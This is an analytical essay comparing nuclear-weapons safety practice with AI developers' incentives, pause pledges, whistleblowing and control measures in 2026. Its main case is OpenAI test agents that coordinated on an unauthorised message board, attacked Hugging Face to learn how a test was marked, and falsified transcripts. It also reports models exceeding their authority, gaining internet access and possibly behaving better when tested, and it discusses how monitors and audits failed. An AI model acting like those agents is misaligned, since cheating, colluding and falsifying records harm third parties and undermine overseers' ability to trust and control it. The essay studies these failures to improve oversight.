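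A delay costs an AI company money in a way that it never cost the Air Force. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one agreement, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Six weeks of those payments come to about $4.3 billion. The company must pay whether or not it trains a new model, though during a delay it can still use the computers to serve customers or do other research.

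The same filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The loss greatly overstates the financial pressure on Anthropic. Mowshowitz explains that it came from revaluing notes as the company's value rose, and that cash flow for the period was positive, at $3.9 billion. The pressure comes more from future commitments, which he puts at roughly $800 billion for computing.

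Competition adds to the pressure. Suppose two companies must each choose between testing a new model for three more months and releasing it immediately. The profits below are invented and in billions of dollars, with the first company's profit listed first.

| | Second company tests | Second company releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **First company tests** | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| **First company releases at once** | 14, 5 | 8, 8 |

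If the second company tests, the first earns 14 by releasing and 10 by testing. If the second releases, the first earns 8 by releasing and 5 by testing. Each company does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both tested than if both released. The table does not include harm to the public, which would make the outcome worse.

An AI company that pauses for six weeks to fix a fault could lose customers to a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar pressure from each other, but an American bomber wing could stop flying for that long without losing its work to another wing. The difference is one of degree, because the armed services did compete for budgets and missions, and Sandia feared losing work to other laboratories.

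### Pledges to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense given the table above, because a company that stops alone may lose its market without making the public much safer. But it also means Anthropic can continue without adequate safeguards when its competitors are close, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

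Other companies had kept similar discretion over their safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision. Some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

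Several companies also measured their models' risk relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards slip across the industry. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts a risk 10 percent higher than that of the other's last model. After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰), although each company exceeded its rival's risk by only 10 percent at a time. By contrast, Carl Walske's 1968 standards for nuclear weapons set a limit of one in a million per accident, regardless of how dangerous Soviet bombs were.

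### The pauses of 2026

Companies did slow down in 2026, sometimes alone. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves for an extended period) broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

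Late that September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authority. The decision compares well with the handling of the SRAM-A missile, which stayed on alert for sixteen years after engineers first warned about it. But holding back a new product is easier than withdrawing one that people already depend on, as Sandia's engineers had found with the older bombs.

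Most of the information about how well OpenAI repaired its defences comes from OpenAI itself. The AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported in October.

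On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea within nine hours. Their endorsements committed them to very little, and in October Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own.

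On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model, the long and costly stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision.

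If Amodei is right about that, Anthropic did something nuclear organisations seldom managed. Strategic Air Command took bombs off its airborne alert flights only after several crashes, and OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents. But the delay is modest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects at Anthropic continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, but that count doesn't show how many serious faults remain.

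Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, rose 16 percent on the day the delay was announced, according to the longer Chinese version of the UA.News article. A broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined a major stock index, so it is impossible to say what investors thought of the delay. One journalist quoted in the article argues that slowing down may suit the companies, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. If so, a pause is weaker evidence of concern for safety than it appears.

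Rivals could solve the problem in the table of profits by agreeing to slow down together, but they might break competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The armed services never had this difficulty, because a defence secretary could order all of them to accept the same rule. Both companies now want common standards, so that a careful company doesn't lose out to a faster one. Amodei wants Congress to write them into law. Critics suspect that established companies would use such rules to keep out smaller competitors, though Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

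### No settled list of forbidden outcomes

Nuclear officers disagreed about how much safety was worth, but they knew which events they had to prevent. Nobody in the Air Force thought an accidental detonation might be acceptable. Walske could set a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental detonation because everyone knew what counted as one.

AI companies have no equivalent list. Anthropic's filing covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, models that resist shutdown and models that pass on hidden flaws to their successors. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and want to focus on harm from systems already in use, such as software that wrongly denies people social services. Someone who fears human extinction and someone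 who fears unfair welfare decisions may both ask a company for more safety, but they would test for different things.

None of the twelve AI companies whose safety policies Stelling and colleagues studied scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero for looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Many of the policies relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them, so a manager under pressure can interpret a limit generously without breaking any rule. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release.

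A checklist is also harder to write for AI development than for a missile crew. Minuteman crews rehearsed a known procedure on a system that changed slowly, and engineers knew what a correct launch looked like. An AI company makes money by building systems that can do things earlier ones could not. A test that was adequate for last year's model may not detect a new ability in this year's, including an ability to evade the test. Nuclear experience applies best to the parts of the work that do repeat, such as controlling access to a model or recording who approved a release.

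AI companies can find ordinary faults in new systems quickly because many people use them every day, whereas a faulty warhead may sit unnoticed for decades. Other failures stay hidden even in daily use. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure concealed it.

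More capable systems may also hide their failures. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. Some of these actions had presumably gone unnoticed until the review.

### Who gets to see the evidence

Governments classify nuclear accidents to keep information from enemies, while companies withhold information to protect trade secrets and customers. In both cases, the people with the most to lose from an honest account decide who may read the evidence. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. By contrast, Congress and its auditors could demand answers from the Air Force, though they often learned of problems late.

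Companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors about important risks, and these warnings take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing. Most nuclear organisations never volunteered that much. But an outsider can read a warning that models might resist shutdown without learning whether last month's tests went badly.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Around the start of October 2026, it then fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three said this was a pretext to punish them for speaking out or working with outside researchers. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no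 longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company secrets.

No independent finding has settled the dispute. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most outsiders who discussed it believed the researchers, but they had not seen the evidence either. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Whatever the real reason, his colleagues saw him lose his job soon afterwards. As with Major Hering's discharge, removing someone who asked questions can discourage others from asking them, even if the organisation had another reason to do it.

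### Shares, dismissal and the freedom to leave

Bomber crews earned temporary promotions through their scores, and missileers hoped perfect tests would get them out of the launch centres. AI researchers, by contrast, receive much of their pay as equity. OpenAI long paid staff partly in units that gave them a capped share of its profits. In January 2026 it switched to ordinary stock units, according to The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). Anthropic uses stock options and, increasingly, stock units.

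Shares give staff a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, but only up to a point. Suppose an employee holds shares worth $2 million (all figures here are invented). Skipping some tests would raise their value by 10 percent if all went well, but would carry a 1 percent chance of a disaster that made them worthless. Her average gain from skipping the tests is

0.99 × $200,000 − 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $178,000

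Her shares give her a reason to do the tests only if the chance of disaster is above one in eleven. She can't lose more than $2 million in shares, however many people the disaster hurts. Her conscience, the law and her own safety may well matter more to her than this sum, but if the chance is below one in eleven, her shares give her a reason to skip the tests.

Shared ownership also gives staff the same mixed motives as LeMay's bomber crews, who lost their promotions together. If reporting a serious fault lowers the share price, every employee who owns shares loses money. This, too, is an inference from how people are paid.

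Unlike missileers, AI researchers who lose confidence in their leaders can quickly resign and join a competitor, so companies that compete for scarce staff have reason to listen to them. In late September Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the government to slow AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at the leading companies. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal messages to describe how staff won a dispute with one of the company's most senior leaders. But the people most worried about safety may be the first to go, which leaves fewer people inside to object.

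Companies can also use money to discourage departing staff from criticising them. In May 2024 Vox reported that staff leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned, perhaps worth millions of dollars, unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the clause existed, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*). One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, implied that he had given up a large sum to leave without signing.

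Vox then reported on documents with Altman's signature that allowed the company to take shares back, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices*. OpenAI apologised and promised never to take away earned shares, to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and to release most former staff from it. The clause could have silenced people even if OpenAI never enforced it, because someone with millions of dollars at stake would not want to risk criticising the company.

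Anthropic's stock market listing has made it easier for its staff to leave with their money. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that employees and certain other shareholders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day, and about 1.6 billion within 76 days, which is until about the beginning of February 2027. Many employees will therefore be able to sell around the time Amodei decides whether to extend the training delay. Employees who are about to sell have more reason than usual to hope for good news, while those who have already sold have less to lose by criticising the company.

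### The case against the comparison

Researchers had compared AI with nuclear technology many times before the events of 2026. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They covered the early attempts to control nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Most were about what governments should do, and few looked closely at what a soldier or engineer gained by reporting a fault.

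Critics of the analogy argue that a nuclear weapon has a narrow military purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that inspectors can detect uranium more easily than they can detect software, and that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled the bomb from the start. They also argue that AI changes faster, and that people agree less about its dangers than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

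Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, warn against past failures and make bold proposals easier to discuss. One study she reviews adapted models of arms races to AI and found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner. Similarly, coded locks helped the United States to spread its weapons more widely across Europe. Her defence is reasonable, but almost any history contains useful warnings, so this is a weak test of an analogy. Passing it doesn't show that a practice that worked on a missile base would work in a company.

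The objection about detecting uranium matters a good deal for a treaty but very little for the incentives inside an organisation. The objection about private companies is much more serious here because it affects who bears the losses from delay and who can order everyone to stop. On both points, Boeing is a closer match to AI companies than Strategic Air Command is. Nuclear forces are still a useful comparison because they worked in secret and had to prevent a first disaster rather than learn from it.

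*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nuclear weapons make a poor comparison for AI, since they involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. It prefers a comparison with civilian nuclear power, whose operators must answer to regulators, insurers and courts. Power plant staff, like Rickover's reactor crews and AI companies, can also learn from small faults in daily use. But plant operators try to run the same process safely for decades, while an AI company expects to replace its best model with a more capable one within months.

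## Which practices could AI developers adopt?

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) made an early case for running AI the way high-reliability organisations run aircraft carriers. He reasoned that every AI system is deployed by an organisation, and that a more powerful technology magnifies that organisation's mistakes. He concluded that in dangerous uses, the people and the software together have to meet the high-reliability standard.

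Dietterich illustrated this with face recognition. Across 15 deployments, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. A well-run force could handle the alarms by having someone check each one. An American officer whose body camera runs the same software has no time to check an alarm when facing a person who may be armed. Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be made reliable.

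His paper is a short note without experiments. It takes the Berkeley group's optimistic findings largely at face value and offers no way to tell in advance which organisations are reliable enough. But he singled out high-reliability organisations' habit of spreading news of a near miss to everyone, instead of along a fixed reporting path, in the hope that it reaches someone who understands it. That habit turned out to matter a great deal at OpenAI in 2026.

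### How OpenAI missed the warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It switched off their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran copies of them as agents that were meant to work alone in an environment without internet access. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

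The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was marked.

OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
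|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An internal software service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known holes and resumed tests on 7 July |
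| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described events in the weeks before the breach as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In early July, OpenAI's responders treated the problem mainly as a software fault, which they repaired in two days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents in July did not realise that a message board existed or why it mattered, even though responders had already connected the activity to it in June.

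Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were, since security teams see many alerts and most are harmless. But restarting the tests on 7 July is hard to defend. Responders already knew that agents had taken over an internal system, and this should have prompted them to ask what else the agents had been doing. As with the warheads flown to Barksdale, people elsewhere were the first to notice that something had gone badly wrong.

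### Two people for dangerous actions

An AI company could require two people to agree before anyone copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model), switches off its safeguards or connects it to the internet. One reason to do so is that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, as the company disclosed in July. The models could reach the internet because an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

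A second person could have caught this before the tests began, but only by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. Someone who just read the same wrong settings would have missed it too. Similarly, everyone at Minot who relied on the paperwork thought the missiles were empty.

OpenAI already uses a partial version of this rule in Codex, its programming tool. When an agent requests an action that needs special permission, a second model reviews the request and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In early experiments on records from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but the reviewer wasn't running during the hacking tests.

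Two-person approval becomes less effective when there is too much to approve. Suppose a team makes 200 requests a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. One reviewer would need more than 33 hours to check them all, so she would approve most of them without a proper check. The company would still have two approvals on record for every action. It would do better to require two approvals only for the few actions that could do serious harm, and to occasionally include a test request that any attentive reviewer should refuse.

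### Copies of one model

The two-person rule protects mainly against errors that the two people don't share, as the earlier calculation about launch crews showed. Copies of one model share nearly all their errors, so having one copy check another adds little protection. AI companies will be tempted to let models do the checking anyway, because models are fast and cheap.

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far of how strongly agents can follow one another. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that were active on the message board as the attack took off, and found that more than 90 percent soon joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group. If these agents had been assigned to guard against each other's misconduct, adding another hundred would have improved safety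 very little.

A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal did not stop the others. A missileer who refused to turn his key was in much the same position, because another crew could launch instead.

Dietterich had suggested building systems from several different models, so that a serious error in one would not decide the outcome. The models have to be substantially different, though. Copies of two models took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Both models came from the same company and probably shared much of their training. A model from another developer might be a better checker, but it could still share some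 weaknesses because developers use similar data and training methods.

The investigators had the same problem. They had far too many records to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

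### Who can stop the work

On an aircraft carrier, the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt flights. An AI company could similarly let a safety engineer stop a test or a training run without the project team's permission. The engineer's pay and promotion should not depend on whether the model is released on time.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent and was the only company to describe such a position in detail. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees safety. The power to recommend is weaker than the power to stop work, as Sandia's engineers found when their advice about older bombs had no effect for years.

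After the attack, OpenAI gave some of its responders the power to end an experiment. They are called at any hour when monitoring produces a very serious alert. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The test in June carried on because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, whereas the new rule would stop it unless somebody showed that it was safe. The Drell panel had wanted the same change for nuclear weapons.

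Stopping a test after an alert is sensible even though most alerts are false. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping a test wastes $200,000 of computing and letting a break-in continue costs $50 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.4 percent ($200,000 ÷ $50 million), so an engineer who is 95 percent sure that an alert is harmless should still stop the test. She is unlikely to do so if her colleagues will blame her for the $200,000. This is why sailors on aircraft carriers aren't punished for halting flights by mistake.

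OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Some of those environments were to stay paused until someone had reviewed them by hand or Anthropic had updated its monitoring tools. OpenAI likewise kept many training and testing jobs on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems. It is better to make restarting work depend on a repair than on a date, because managers can wait out a date without fixing anything.

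Anthropic has also moved staff towards safety work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that about 150 product engineers had been focusing on security, reliability and privacy since early April, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes them as on secondment. This is a large commitment, but the careers of engineers who expect to return to product teams still depend on product work.

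The power to stop work can become symbolic if nobody uses it. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts and a culture that rewards "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. A board could check whether its safety staff have real power by asking how often they stopped something in the past year, how often a manager overruled them, and what happened to their careers afterwards. OpenAI's staff have particular reason to care about the career question after the company's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers.

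### Reporting near misses

AI companies' systems keep detailed records of what agents do, so investigators can find many near misses without anyone having to confess. Bomber wings had no comparable way to search a year of bomb-loadings for skipped checks. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found six in which a model had got into the systems of a real organisation.

The advantage depends on someone reading the records. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training and testing. It now aims to monitor every job in which a model can use tools. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood.

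Records also can't show everything a person knows. An engineer may have copied the wrong settings or ignored an odd result because a deadline was close, and she will say so more readily if she expects help instead of dismissal. Asking about causes also tends to uncover more. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased during one of the research model's training runs. The models were responding to a score, much as LeMay's wings did. An inquiry that stopped at the on-call staff who let the June test continue would have missed the role of training.

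Governments have begun to write some of these duties into law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including for models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy. A company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less, so the law may encourage vague policies. The law also protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. Other employees who reported the same danger, such as product engineers, would have to rely on more general laws.

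European law has another gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never released it. Rules that apply only after release would miss many important incidents, because companies test their most capable models before releasing them.

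Near-miss reporting becomes a formality when managers count reports, because staff will report trivia if a high number is rewarded and nothing if a low number is. A more useful measure is how long a report takes to lead to a change, and whether other teams hear about it. By that measure, OpenAI did badly in May and June, although its staff noticed the problem twice.

### Screening people and models

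A few people in each company can copy its best model or turn off its safeguards. Checking their backgrounds is reasonable, because a stolen model can't be recovered. The history of the Personnel Reliability Program suggests keeping the list of such jobs short, suspending people briefly and without a permanent mark on their records, and leaving the decision to a manager who knows the person. It also suggests that inspectors should not see medical files. A private employer would have much less right to see those files than a military commander does, and would probably lose good staff by asking for them.

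Staff screening would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because the models caused the harm. Models increasingly have the kind of access that was once a reason to screen people. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials for an internal service. OpenAI stopped handing out the shared credentials in July.

Companies screen models before release, but the screening has some of the same weaknesses as background checks. Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release had not warned it that its models could misbehave this badly. It has since added tests that target the problem directly. One of them is a hacking exercise that is set up wrongly and has no legitimate solution, to see whether a model will go outside the exercise to solve it. This resembles asking a missile officer about a fault that isn't in the manual, and is probably a better test of character than another exercise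 with a correct answer.

Such tests cover only the situations a company thought of. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) warns that passing a test may itself be a sign of deception. Companies therefore need to keep monitoring models after release, as commanders do with people who have passed screening.

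If a company rewards teams for getting models through screening, they will train the models to pass. The scores would then show as little about the models as the perfect marks at Malmstrom did about the missile officers. Keeping some tests secret from the people who train the models would help.

### Outside inspection

Companies mostly check their own safety claims. Seven of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for internal audit. Researchers also rarely check one another's claims. Navaie looked at ten papers on keeping AI systems under human control and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, though, and he judged them alone.

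Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts with access to confidential information should regularly examine whole companies as well as individual models. They describe four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. The lowest matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, with more access and less reliance on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

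The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the value of outside investigators and how a company can limit them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 unedited records of agents at work. They took no fee, but OpenAI let them use its model for the analysis for free, a benefit they valued at roughly $400,000. They published much that embarrassed the company.

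But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed in advance on seven questions, nearly all about how the agents behaved. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how staff had handled the warnings or whether the planned repairs would be enough. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts they marked. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI for an account of what its managers did, though it has an independent account of the agents' behaviour.

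That gap is serious because the nuclear record suggests that managers' decisions are usually what most needs outside review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover causes in training and whether the proposed remedies address them. This could take weeks or months. A critic commenting on the investigation wanted AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access that American air crash investigators have, by law if necessary.

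Inspectors also need to know whether the records are true. Many of the agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a marker to read them and look for cheating, although OpenAI's marking system did not read transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied, all of them small and obvious tests of the falsification method.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are present every day can see how people behave when no inspection is due, which the inspectors at Minot rarely could. But they may also grow close to their hosts, as Charles Perrow suspected the Berkeley researchers had. Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI,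 signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so its value will depend on which auditors the companies choose and what they let them see.

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They want rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and a separate body to check the auditors. They also want an audit's findings to expire when the system changes, which may happen within weeks at an AI company. These are good safeguards, but frequent inspections can become an aim in themselves, as they did in the missile force.

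Developers could also be required to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer might argue that its model can't do serious harm, that its controls would stop the model from doing so, or that the model is unlikely to try. Outsiders can challenge the weakest step in such an argument, which is harder to do with a list of completed tests. Before July, OpenAI could have made a plausible case that its test agents were isolated from the internet. A good critic would have asked about the shared software service that all the agents could reach, but a reviewer who only checked that the document had every required heading would have missed it.

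### Rehearsing emergencies

OpenAI's responders began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, within hours of the alert, but shutting down the research model everywhere took much longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. On 29 July, however, they found another version still running. Developers should know before an emergency how many copies of a dangerous model are running and where they are.

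A company could practise this without warning, as LeMay's inspectors did. Someone would name a model and time how long staff take to find and stop every copy. The drill could also test whether the person on call knows they may stop work without permission, and whether they can reach anyone at a partner company. Dietterich noted that teams in high-reliability organisations practise handling surprises, including quickly assembling people who don't normally work together. OpenAI found that it needed to do this because the attack did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

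OpenAI is building tools to halt all tests of a given model or type of task across the company, and it wants tests to stop automatically if nobody answers an alert. It also plans to regularly use its own models to attack its defences. Drills are the way to find out whether the tools work.

A drill can cause the emergency it is meant to prepare for. The Hugging Face attack began as a test, and so did the false missile warnings at Moorestown in 1962 and NORAD in 1979. Even a test that goes as planned can have unwanted effects. In an incident reported on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found no resulting harm. Drills with dangerous models need to be kept as separate from real systems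 as Britain keeps its practice firing messages.

Drills are less useful when staff know the date in advance. A company that announces an exercise a month ahead will learn only how well its best staff handle an emergency they have prepared for.

### Did these methods work in hospitals?

The best-known places where managers have deliberately tried to introduce high-reliability methods are hospitals. The blog post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* describes one programme whose managers reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. If that is right, an ordinary organisation can become much safer by changing how its people work, which the studies of aircraft carriers could not show.

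The hospital counted an event as serious if it departed from the accepted standard of care, reached the patient and caused more than minor temporary harm. Staff reported anything unusual, and a risk specialist decided whether to ask the chief medical officer for an investigation. New staff learned during induction how to report, and safety coaches and regular briefings reminded them. Doctors had no formal training in reporting and usually passed their concerns to nurses.

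The hospital's own staff judged what had gone wrong, and "the accepted standard" leaves room for interpretation. If staff became slightly more reluctant to call an event serious, the count would fall even if patients were no safer. Strategic Air Command's practice bombing scores were misleading for a similar reason, because the people being measured controlled the conditions. The hospital's system also relied on doctors to report errors, and they probably knew about many of the worst ones.

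A count of zero serious events is also weaker evidence that the programme works when such events are rare. If a hospital averages one a year, it has about a 37 percent chance of a year without any, even if nothing changes. If it averages three, the chance is about 5 percent. Several years without one would be much harder to explain by luck, but could still reflect changes in treatment, staffing or reporting. To separate the programme's effect from these, researchers would need comparable hospitals that did not adopt it, and a measure that staff can't easily reclassify, such as deaths.

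The post's author doubted the figure of zero and later guessed that the published graph was exaggerated, but still thought the graph might indicate the minimum time such a culture change takes. Nine years is a very long time for an AI company. The hospital case makes it plausible that these methods can reduce everyday errors. It is weak evidence that they can prevent a rare catastrophe, because a hospital treats patients every day and can learn from them.

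### Can research follow a checklist?

The same post adds to the earlier objection that checklists suit missile crews better than AI developers. Air traffic controllers and carrier crews usually find out quickly when they make a mistake, but AI researchers often don't. Deferring to experts may not help much either, because the people who know most about making a model more capable may not be good at imagining how it could go wrong.

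The objection is right about the research itself. A checklist from early 2026 probably would not have included a check for whether the agents had started a message board, because people mostly add items to checklists after an accident.

A checklist can help with the routine work around the research, such as checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to "a failure of operational security", along with faults in how its models behaved. For events nobody foresaw, a company needs a simple rule that doesn't depend on recognising them, such as OpenAI's rule to pause when staff can't explain an alert in 30 minutes.

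Slow feedback is also less of a problem than it seems, because developers get plenty of feedback about minor failures if they look for it. Anthropic could examine more than 140,000 test runs, and OpenAI had about six weeks of small warnings before the attack. Developers would get no feedback about a first catastrophe, however, until it happened.

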